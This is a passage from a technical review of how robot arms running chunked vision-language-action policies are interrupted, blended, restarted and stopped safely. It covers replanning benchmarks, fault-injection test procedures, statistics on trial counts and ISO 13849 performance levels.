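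1. For each task, an operator records 40 demonstrations in which the scene stays the same and 160 in which something changes partway through. The team fine-tunes π0.5 on the first 40 only, so the policy predicts what the robot would do if nothing happened.
2. The policy predicts a chunk from every possible starting moment in all 200 demonstrations. For each k up to H − d, the program compares the first k predicted actions with the k actions that the operator actually made. The mean squared difference is the event score. If the operator swerved around a hand, the score is high.
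3. The network learns to predict this score from the image at the start of the chunk and the image k steps later. It reuses the policy's own image encoder, which makes it fast enough to run 15 times per second.

The score should therefore stay low for changes that did not affect what the operator did, such as a shadow moving across the table.

The threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores from the unchanging demonstrations, and the model starts early only if two checks in a row exceed it. If the checks were independent, this would happen about once every seven seconds even if nothing had changed. That rate is acceptable here because a false alarm adds only one call to the model and one join between chunks, but it would be far too high for a monitor that stops the robot. With no alarm, the robot runs 45 of the 50 actions in a chunk, or 1.5 s of motion, before it calls the model again.

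At 30 actions per second, two checks take between 67 and 133 ms, and the new chunk arrives 167 ms later. The checks pause while the model is computing, which adds up to another 167 ms if a hand appears just after a call begins. So the first new action comes 0.23 to 0.47 s after the hand appears.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that had to pick up a cube and carry it to a plate. During the carry, a person put a hand in the arm's path and moved it to block the new path whenever the arm changed course. In a second task, the arm had to place an object on a plate that a person kept pulling away. The table gives success rates, each over 20 attempts. The gap is the number of control periods between the end of one model call and the start of the next.

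| Method | Picking up the cube | Getting past the moving hand | Whole cube task | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| RTC | 15% | 95% | 15% | 40% |
| Fixed gap of 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed gap of 5 | 15% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Fixed gap of 45 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Event-triggered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The event trigger was hardly better at avoiding the hand than frequent replanning, since 20 successes out of 20 and 18 or 19 out of 20 are too close to tell apart. It was better at grasping, because frequent joins disturbed the gripper's fine movements and made it push the cube away before it could close. The frequency of the joins cannot fully explain RTC's failures, though, because RTC ran with a gap of 20 and never picked up the cube when the hand stayed still, while a fixed gap of 25 always did.

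These trials are among the few in which a person blocks a policy's path partway through a chunk, but 20 attempts without contact are compatible with a true contact rate as high as about one in seven. Every method also got past a stationary hand in all 20 attempts, which shows that this policy could already go around one. For a policy that can't, starting the model early would only produce the wrong plan sooner. The network learned from demonstrations of particular changes, so a hazard unlike them may not raise the score.

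### Blending the old plan into the new one

When an event starts the model early, the new chunk arrives while the old one still has many actions left. Wu and colleagues average the two where they overlap. If N actions overlap, the robot runs w(k) · old + (1 − w(k)) · new, where k counts from 0 and

w(k) = (e^(−βk/(N − 1)) − e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The weight of the old plan falls from 1 to 0 across the overlap, and β = 1.2 makes it fall a little faster at the beginning.

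Suppose the alarm comes after 10 actions of a 50-action chunk, with d = 5. Five more actions run while the model computes, which leaves 35 to blend.

| Overlapping action (k) | Time after the new chunk arrives | Weight of the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | 1 |
| 5 | 167 ms | 0.77 |
| 10 | 333 ms | 0.57 |
| 12 | 400 ms | 0.51 |
| 20 | 667 ms | 0.28 |
| 34 | 1,133 ms | 0 |

The old plan keeps more than half the weight for about 12 actions, or 0.4 s. This works when a plate has moved, because the old and new plans lead to nearby places with usually free space between them, and the arm curves gently from one path to the other.

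Blending is much harder to justify when a hand is in the path. If the old plan moves the tool towards the hand at 0.5 m/s and the new one tells it to stay where it is, the blended commands still carry the tool forward by 103 mm over nearly half a second before they bring it back. Braking would take 63 mm and a quarter of a second. The tool also travels 117 to 150 mm during the two checks and the model call, so with blending it would travel at least 220 mm and hit a hand that was 200 mm away. Wu and colleagues don't report the arm's speed or how far away the hand was, so their successful trials may have allowed more room.

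Averaging two plans can also steer the arm into the hand if the plans pass the hand on opposite sides. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, temporal ensembling made π0.5's motion much smoother but reduced its success rate from 94.8% to 82.7%, which they attribute to such in-between actions.

Still, abrupt switching did no better in the hand trials. DynamicVLA, which replans continuously and switches to each new chunk without blending, never got past the moving hand, while the version with blending and a gap of 0 did so in 19 of 20 attempts. Blending is therefore a reasonable default when a change puts only the task at risk. If the monitor detects a person in the path, the veto should override blending and brake the arm.

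### What discarding the queue does for the task

Emptying the queue removes dangerous actions, but it doesn't necessarily help the policy do better at its task. Two benchmarks test this by changing a simulated scene while the robot is moving.

The earlier one comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*. It runs each of 8,000 cases twice with identical actions until just before the grasp, then makes one change in the second run, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. On a subset of 800 cases, Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions the policies ran before taking a new observation. The loss remained at every setting, so stale actions cannot account for all of it.

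*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) adds a third run to separate the difficulty of the changed scene from the effect of encountering it mid-motion. Each task is a chain of five instructions, and the three runs are identical until one of those instructions begins.

- In the Base run, nothing changes.
- In the Pre run, the change is already there when the instruction begins.
- In the Mid run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving.

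Ten policies were each tested on 1,526 cases not used to form the hypotheses. On the eight main types of change, they lost 4.4 to 9.9 points between Base and Mid. The effect of timing depended on what changed. Changes that affect only what the robot sees, such as camera noise or new lighting, lowered scores by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start. For physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, the difference was −0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 0.9).

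A diagnostic run then tested the queue directly by applying the change in mid-motion, discarding the remaining actions and making the policy replan immediately. The table shows how much discarding the actions lowered success when only the view had changed. A negative number means that discarding them helped.

| Policy | Actions run per chunk | Points lost by discarding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
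| X-VLA | 20 | 4.7 | 2.4 to 7.1 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | 5.1 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| UniVLA | 12 | 2.1 | −1.0 to 5.2 |
| FLOWER | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| MoDE | 10 | 0.2 | −1.6 to 1.9 |
| π0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.2 |

The two policies that run the most actions per chunk lost the most, probably because they had more good actions to throw away.

One would expect the opposite for physical changes, but the evidence is weak. Pakdamansavoji ran this test on only three policies, with 67 to 79 cases each. Discarding the queue improved X-VLA by 5.8 points and FLOWER by 1.3 but worsened MoDE by 3.0, and all three intervals include zero. In a related test, FLOWER dropped 8.5 points under physical changes, and emptying the queue at exactly the right moment recovered about 2.3 of those points.

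The benefit is small partly because the policies mostly do respond when a block moves. The gripper usually turned towards the block's new position within a few steps, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failed attempts. A fresher plan does not fix failures that happen after the gripper has turned the right way.

These results don't justify keeping the queue after a safety veto, because both benchmarks score whether the robot finishes its task. Pakdamansavoji also did not analyse contacts with other objects. In *LIBERO-MAX*, obstacles in the path lowered the policies' scores by only 1.8 to 8.3 points, but a robot that bumped the obstacle and then finished would still have counted as successful.

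The results suggest that a program should not empty the queue at every surprise. Pakdamansavoji tried an automatic rule for FLOWER that generates a new chunk every two steps and discards the old one if the two differ strongly. The rule recovered 1.5 points after physical changes and lost 1.8 after visual ones, though neither effect is clearly different from zero. It also made the runs take about five times as long. The suggested next step is a rule that keeps the old actions when only the view is corrupted and drops them when an object has moved.

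### When a camera fails

A camera failure mid-chunk is the clearest case where the old plan may be better than the new one. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at 1,000 moments when blur or fog suddenly affected the images, measuring how far each plan was from the one the policy would have made with a clear view. The median distance was 0.643 for the unused part of the old chunk and 1.294 for the new chunk.

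*Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. In its benchmark of 18 simulated kitchen tasks, as soon as a camera fails, the program discards the rest of the chunk and has the policy generate a new one, while the camera stays off. The table shows the share of π0.5's normally successful attempts that it still completed, averaged over the tasks.

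| Cameras lost | Failure 30% of the way through | Failure 60% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| All third-person views | 34.0% | 47.6% |
| All cameras | 3.8% | 17.6% |

No comparison run finished the old chunk first, so these figures cannot show whether replanning at once helped or hurt. A chunk lasts only a second or two, while the robot had to work without the camera for the rest of the task. But the figures do show that a new chunk is of little use if the policy cannot see what it needs. Preparing the policy for missing cameras made a bigger difference. Jiang and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 with cameras missing and filled in some of the lost views with predicted images, which raised its figure for an early wrist-camera failure from 16.5% to 45.7%.

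A robot arm working near people should stop if its camera fails, then wait until the camera works again. The old chunk is a good path to brake along because the policy planned it with a clear view, but it doesn't account for anyone who has arrived since.

### Before the arm moves again

Resuming requires stronger evidence than stopping did. One clear image may only mean that the detector missed the hand or that the gripper was hiding it. The monitor should see the whole space the arm is about to pass through and find it empty several times in a row. If each check takes 0.24 s, five clear results take 1.2 s, an acceptable delay because the arm is at rest. Repeated checks add little protection if the same blind spot affects all of them, so a second camera angle helps more than a sixth check. TRIP leaves the decision to resume to its agent, but a fixed rule like this one can still override that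 decision.

The new chunk must start from the arm's actual position. Someone may have pushed the arm aside during the hold, and even an untouched arm may have settled short of its last target. If the policy outputs absolute positions and a person has pushed the arm back by 100 mm, the next action in the old chunk would require it to cover that distance in 20 ms, a speed of 5 m/s. If the policy outputs relative movements, a program that adds them to the last commanded position will first pull the arm back to where it was before the push. Römer and colleagues avoid this by adding the relative movements to the measured joint angles at the start of every chunk.

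A policy can still complete a task after the arm is displaced. When Pakdamansavoji pushed the simulated gripper 5 or 10 cm sideways, success fell by 4.2 points on average. When a block slipped out of the gripper, success fell by 4.9 points. The program should still check what the gripper is holding, because the policy may otherwise make the motion of putting down a cup it isn't holding.

Sending the arm back to where it began throws away progress. In another diagnostic run, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction after a visual change. All ten policies then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than if they had carried on. They had more of the task left to do in the same number of remaining steps.

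A pause can also cause errors in a policy that receives joint speeds as input, because demonstrations rarely include an arm stopped partway through a reach. Policies without speed inputs, like those of Römer and colleagues, are less affected by a pause.

The hold also causes problems for policies that remember earlier images. GR-1 and Seer-Large, two of the policies in *CALVIN-MAX*, plan from the last ten frames. If the program stops sending frames during the hold, the policy resumes with a memory of the scene before the veto, perhaps with the hand still in it. If it keeps sending them, the memory fills with images of a motionless arm, which may lead the policy to keep still. Clearing the memory solves both problems, but the policy may then forget what it has already done, such as adding salt to a pot. A program could clear the recent frames and keep a separate record of completed steps.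 *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) describes a way to find when old frames stopped being reliable. The method compares the unused end of the old chunk with the start of the new one and treats a large difference as a sign that the scene has changed.

Waiting for the scene to return to normal can help. When Pakdamansavoji moved a block and put it back ten steps later, X-VLA's performance fell by 11.6 points, compared with 30.2 when the block stayed in its new place. The difference was smaller for FLOWER and MoDE, and with fewer than 50 cases per policy it could be due to chance. When a change remained, policies that completed the affected instruction were still 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one.

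### Breaking a loop of stops and restarts

Suppose the robot stops whenever a person is within 0.6 m and resumes as soon as they are further away. Someone who stands at that distance and shifts their weight will make the arm start and stop indefinitely. Resuming only once the person is 0.9 m away prevents this, as does holding still for at least a second or two after each stop.

Restarts cause especially long delays for policies that begin each chunk slowly. If the first eight actions move the arm 1 mm each at 20 actions per second, a veto every 0.4 s limits the arm to 8 mm per attempt. A 200 mm reach would then take 25 attempts.

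Another kind of loop occurs when the obstacle stays where it is. The fresh chunk comes from the same policy and almost the same image, so the arm heads for the same bottle and the monitor stops it again. Safety filters in general have this weakness. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a planner for groups of robots, adds constraints that require progress towards intermediate waypoints, so that a robot moves on even when staying put would be safe.

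For a single arm, the control program can count restarts and record, after each veto, how close the arm has come to its current goal. If three restarts in a row bring the arm no closer, the program stops requesting new chunks from the policy and passes the problem to a planner or a person. The program should also report what went wrong to the planner. In *ChunkAct* (2026), where each "chunk" is a stored routine for a whole step of the task, a failed routine returns an error code identifying the type of failure. The planner then looks at the scene again and finds the target again, repeats the failed step, or falls back on simpler movements. After repeated vetoes, the planner could also ask someone to move the bottle.

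The counter should change only the plan. If it also relaxed the monitor's threshold after several stops, a person who stayed near the robot would gradually lose their protection.

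## Testing whether the interrupt works

A builder can test the whole interrupt by repeatedly moving a dummy hand into the arm's path and recording how long the arm takes to come to rest. The hand has to appear at many points in the chunk, because some faults occur only when a veto coincides with another event, such as the arrival of a new chunk.

The procedure below continues the earlier example. A new chunk takes over every 500 ms (s = 25, Δt = 20 ms), and the model starts computing the next one after 380 ms. The tool moves at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 200 mm away. The monitor checks the scene every 100 ms, and its veto takes effect 40 to 160 ms after the hand appears.

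1. Decide what counts as a pass before the first trial. Here the arm must stop short of the hand and stay still until someone lifts the veto.
2. Mount a padded dummy hand on a fast actuator, with a light barrier that records when the hand enters the path. Choose a part of the task in which the arm moves at its top speed.
3. Divide the 500 ms into 25 slots of 20 ms. Present the hand once in each slot, at a random moment within it, and take the slots in random order.
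4. Add trials just after the model starts computing, when the coming chunk cannot take the hand into account, and just before that chunk takes over.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the faults described below, and run further trials with harmless events that should not stop the arm.

Testing at one fixed moment can hide a serious fault. Suppose the program requests no new chunks after a veto but still accepts one already on its way. If the hand always appears 200 ms into the chunk, the veto takes effect between 240 and 360 ms. The model has not started on the next chunk by then, so the faulty program passes every trial. It fails only when the veto takes effect between 380 and 500 ms.

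Testing at a fixed moment can also miss the monitor's slowest response. The monitor checks exactly five times per chunk, so if the hand always appears at the same point, the wait for the next check is the same in every trial unless the timers drift. The tester might measure 45 ms every time and never see 160 ms. Random timing avoids this, but if a fault occurs in only one of the 25 slots, 30 random trials have a 29% chance of missing it.

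### What the log should contain

The table shows logs from a working system and two faulty ones. Times are in milliseconds after the hand appears, and the arm takes 20 ms to start following a new command.

| Event | Working stop | Veto read only between chunks | Late chunk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's position in the chunk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Monitor's first image of the hand | 70 | 70 | 15 |
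| Detection | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Veto reaches the control loop | 110 | 110 | 55 |
| Last old action before braking | 100 | 280 | 40 |
| First braking command | 120 | 300 | 60 |
| Arm starts to slow | 140 | 320 | 80 |
| Standstill | 390 | None before contact at 420 | None before contact at about 410 |
| Later motion | None | – | Arm speeds up again from 120 |

In the first log, the working system stops the arm 67 mm short of the hand. In the second, the monitor is just as fast, but the control loop sends nine more old actions after the veto arrives, and the tool hits the hand at 0.3 m/s. Braking starts soonest in the third log, but the late chunk then arrives at 100 ms, and the tool hits the hand at full speed. If the logs ended at the first braking command, the third system would look like the best of the three.

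Each interval has its own likely causes when it is too long.

| Interval | Expected | Likely causes of a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Hand appears to first image | 0–100 ms | A blind spot, dropped frames, or a monitor still busy with an earlier image |
| First image to detection | 30 ms | An overloaded processor, or a hand that the monitor recognises only after several images |
| Detection to veto received | 10 ms | Network delay |
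| Veto received to braking command | 0–20 ms | A control loop that reads messages only between chunks |
| Braking command to slowing | 20 ms | A controller that smooths or extrapolates earlier commands |
| Slowing to standstill | 250 ms | A heavy load or weak brakes |
| Standstill to next motion | Only after release | A late chunk, or a restart rule that lifts the veto too early |

All these times need a common clock. If the monitor's clock runs 30 ms ahead of the robot's and a veto takes 10 ms to arrive, the log will show it arriving 20 ms before the monitor sent it. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (*NavGPT-3*, 2026) recorded every event on one synchronized clock when they tested a four-legged robot. They counted the robot as halted only when a separate speed measurement stayed below a threshold for a set time, because a robot's software can accept a stop command while the robot is still moving.

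### Adding faults

The easiest fault to add is network delay, which Black and colleagues used in their tests of real-time chunking. In this example, an extra 200 ms leaves a chunk unfinished for 320 of every 500 ms, so a veto arrives during that period 64% of the time instead of 24%. The robot should still take the same time to stop. If it doesn't, the veto probably shares a network connection or a program thread with the policy. In a few trials, testers should also hold a chunk back until after someone has lifted the veto, to check that the program still rejects that chunk.

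To test how the robot handles a monitor failure, the tester should kill the monitor's process in some trials and freeze it in others, since a frozen process may keep its connection open and appear to be working. The newest cleared image is normally 40 to 140 ms old, so the control loop could use an age limit of 200 ms. With that limit, the loop should start braking within 220 ms of the last cleared image, although the log will show no detection. Even if the hand appears immediately after that image, the arm stops just under 20 mm short of the hand.

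In the full-queue test, the program loads all 50 actions just before the hand appears. The robot should start braking as quickly as it does when the queue is nearly empty. A delay of up to a second would mean the program is executing the old actions instead of deleting them.

Faults can be much worse in combination. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran π0.5 through 4,000 simulated episodes with different delays and camera angles. They counted a violation if the robot knocked an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 N. With the usual camera angle, a 400 ms delay raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8.0%. With the camera rotated 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. These robots had no monitor, but the result supports repeating the delay trials with a shifted camera or poor lighting.

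### Published stop times

No published study appears to report how long an arm running a chunked VLA policy takes to come to a standstill after a hazard appears. The closest measurements come from Zhou and colleagues' four-legged robot, which predicts eight waypoints but runs only one before predicting again, so it has much less committed motion than an arm with 25 actions to run.

In each of 30 trials per setup, a soft obstacle entered a protected zone around the robot. In the best setup, a laser-scanner alarm immediately revoked the robot's permission to move, and the 95th percentile of the halt time was 180 ms. When the alarm had to wait for the next regular control step, the 95th percentile was 1,310 ms and the robot missed 5 of 30 stops. In the slowest setup, it was 2,150 ms and the robot missed 9. That percentile presumably covers only the trials in which the robot halted, since a missed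 stop has no halt time.

Zhou and colleagues also re-sent old commands whose permission had been revoked. Their best setup still accepted a revoked command in 1 of 30 trials, so this test is worth running even if the program numbers its chunks.

Other published figures cover only part of the chain. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor that can interrupt a chunk and reports a 95th percentile computation time of 27.57 ms, which excludes transmitting the veto and braking. A test that scored only the time of the decision would count one case in *HomeSafe-Bench* as a success even though the robot stops too late. The monitor issues a halt command at 2.33 s, before a spill reaches a radio at 2.60 s, but further delays in the system postpone the physical stop until 3.89 s.

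*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* measures the full response to one fault, a lost communication link. The Siemens team cut the link to a humanoid in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Their timing budget allows up to 192 ms to detect the loss and 1.0 s to stop, or about 1.2 s in total. The slowest trial took slightly longer, so the whole chain is worth measuring even when every stage has its own limit.

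### Why the mean is not enough

The report should give the slowest trial and the upper percentiles, because a mean can hide slow reactions. Suppose a system reacts in 100 ms in 95% of trials and in 600 ms in the rest. Its mean of 125 ms is well within the time available in the example, but the arm still hits the hand in one trial out of twenty. *Social Humanoid* (2026) gives the 50th and 95th percentiles for each stage of a humanoid's control system, from 200 measurements. The total needs its own percentiles, because the stages may not all be slow at the same time.

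Small tests often miss the slow responses. The slowest of n independent trials reaches the true 95th percentile of response time with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 40% for ten trials, the number ISO 13855 uses, and 79% for 30. Raising it to 95% takes 59 trials.

### How many trials to run

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

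p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' VITA-E robot obeyed a spoken stop in 30 of 30 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. Siemens ran 12 trials, too few to rule out a failure rate of 22%.

Twelve rounds of the 25 slots make 300 trials, enough to show an average failure rate below 1% if none fail. If one fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim. A tester who fixes the fault instead should restart the count, because the earlier successes came from the unfixed system. Each slot has only 12 trials, so it makes sense to add more in the slots where the arm stopped closest to the hand.

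These numbers apply to independent trials, and the time steps within a trial aren't independent. *VLA-Corrector*'s monitor met its deadline at all 500 measured steps. If the steps were independent, that result would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of missed deadlines. But at ten steps per second, 500 steps last only 50 seconds, during which the processor's temperature and the other programs running on it may hardly change. Detection errors aren't independent either, because an error in one image tends to recur in the next.

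A standard correction for N steps in groups of m, with correlation ρ between steps in the same group, is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

If steps within a trial have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the 500 steps from ten 50-step trials are equivalent to about 11 independent observations. A simpler approach is to count one result per trial. When trials share a starting situation, the confidence interval should treat them as a group. Liu and Thapa Magar did this by resampling all the episodes from a starting situation together, and Pakdamansavoji did the same with whole chains of instructions in *CALVIN-MAX*.

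The range of test conditions also limits how far the result generalizes. Three hundred trials with one bare hand under one lamp provide little evidence about whether the interrupt works with gloves, with sleeves or in a dark room.

### Reporting safety and task success together

A robot that never moves will pass every hazard trial that scores only safety, so tests should measure task completion too. Chen and colleagues' fixed distance rule was safer than TRIP but completed less than half as many tasks. Römer and colleagues reported both safety and task success, which let them show that braking with PACS barely reduced task success. Results from hazard trials should include four counts: tasks finished with contact, finished without contact, unfinished with contact, and unfinished without contact. They should also include how often the robot resumed correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests,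 the robot finished the remaining task without help after 80% of interruptions in the best setup and 53% in the worst.

Trials with harmless events show how often the robot stops unnecessarily. The false-alarm rate chosen during tuning does not reliably predict the rate in use. One of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' monitors was tuned to 5% but reached 26.5%. Some trials should contain no event, to measure how often the arm stops or drops a cup by itself. Otherwise, these failures would be wrongly attributed to the monitor.

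Task success also doesn't measure how dangerous the failures are. In Liu and Thapa Magar's tests with the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the share of failed episodes that included a safety violation rose from 44% with no delay to 62% with a 400 ms delay.

### Simulations that pause

TRIP's simulator pauses while models compute, so no decision can come too late. One of its episodes takes about 12 minutes to run but covers only 1.5 minutes of robot time. Tests in this kind of simulator can show whether a monitor recognises a hazard and chooses a sensible response, but not whether the response would arrive in time.

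A simulator can imitate the delay by letting the robot and the person keep moving during it. Liu and Thapa Magar computed each chunk from an observation k steps old, where k is the delay divided by the control period, and kept the previous chunk running until the new one was due. A tester can hold back the monitor's vetoes in the same way, using delays recorded on the real computer, including the slowest ones. This makes it easy to run thousands of trials, but a simulation contains only the delays that the tester puts into it, so finding a control loop that occasionally stalls requires the real robot.

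### Performance levels

Industrial safety standards rate the reliability of a safety function by its performance level (PL), which ISO 13849-1 defines on a scale from a to e. Earlier editions of ISO 10218 required robots' safety functions in general to meet PL d and tolerate any single fault. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition has largely dropped this rule. An annex lists a default level for each function, including PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level after a more extensive risk assessment.

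*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) lists the new edition as a harmonised standard, so machines that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding EU safety requirements. The listing ends on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive.

According to the compliance website Certifico, ISO 13849-1 defines performance level (PL) c as at least 1 but fewer than 3 dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and PL d as at least 0.1 but fewer than 1. Trials with a dummy hand cannot establish rates this low. Showing fewer than one failure per million hours at 95% confidence would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation.

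Engineers therefore calculate the level from component failure data, the system's structure, its self-tests and its protection against faults that disable several parts at once. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to an earlier edition of ISO 13849, explains that design and software faults need separate measures, and that a safety function reduces risk only if its designers defined it correctly. The calculation covers every stage from the sensor to the motor. In the emergency-stop example that the Siemens team uses for comparison, the failure rates of the three stages total 0.00735 per million hours, which meets PL e. The last stage is a pair of monitored switches that cut motor power.

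A learned monitor is hard to fit into this calculation because it can miss a hand while all its hardware is working. If a hand entered the path once an hour and the monitor missed 1% of them, it would fail 10,000 times per million hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for PL d. The same monitor could quite easily pass the 30-trial test. Where the risk assessment calls for PL d, a rated sensor and the robot's own protective stop have to provide it. The learned monitor can brake the arm before the protective stop does.
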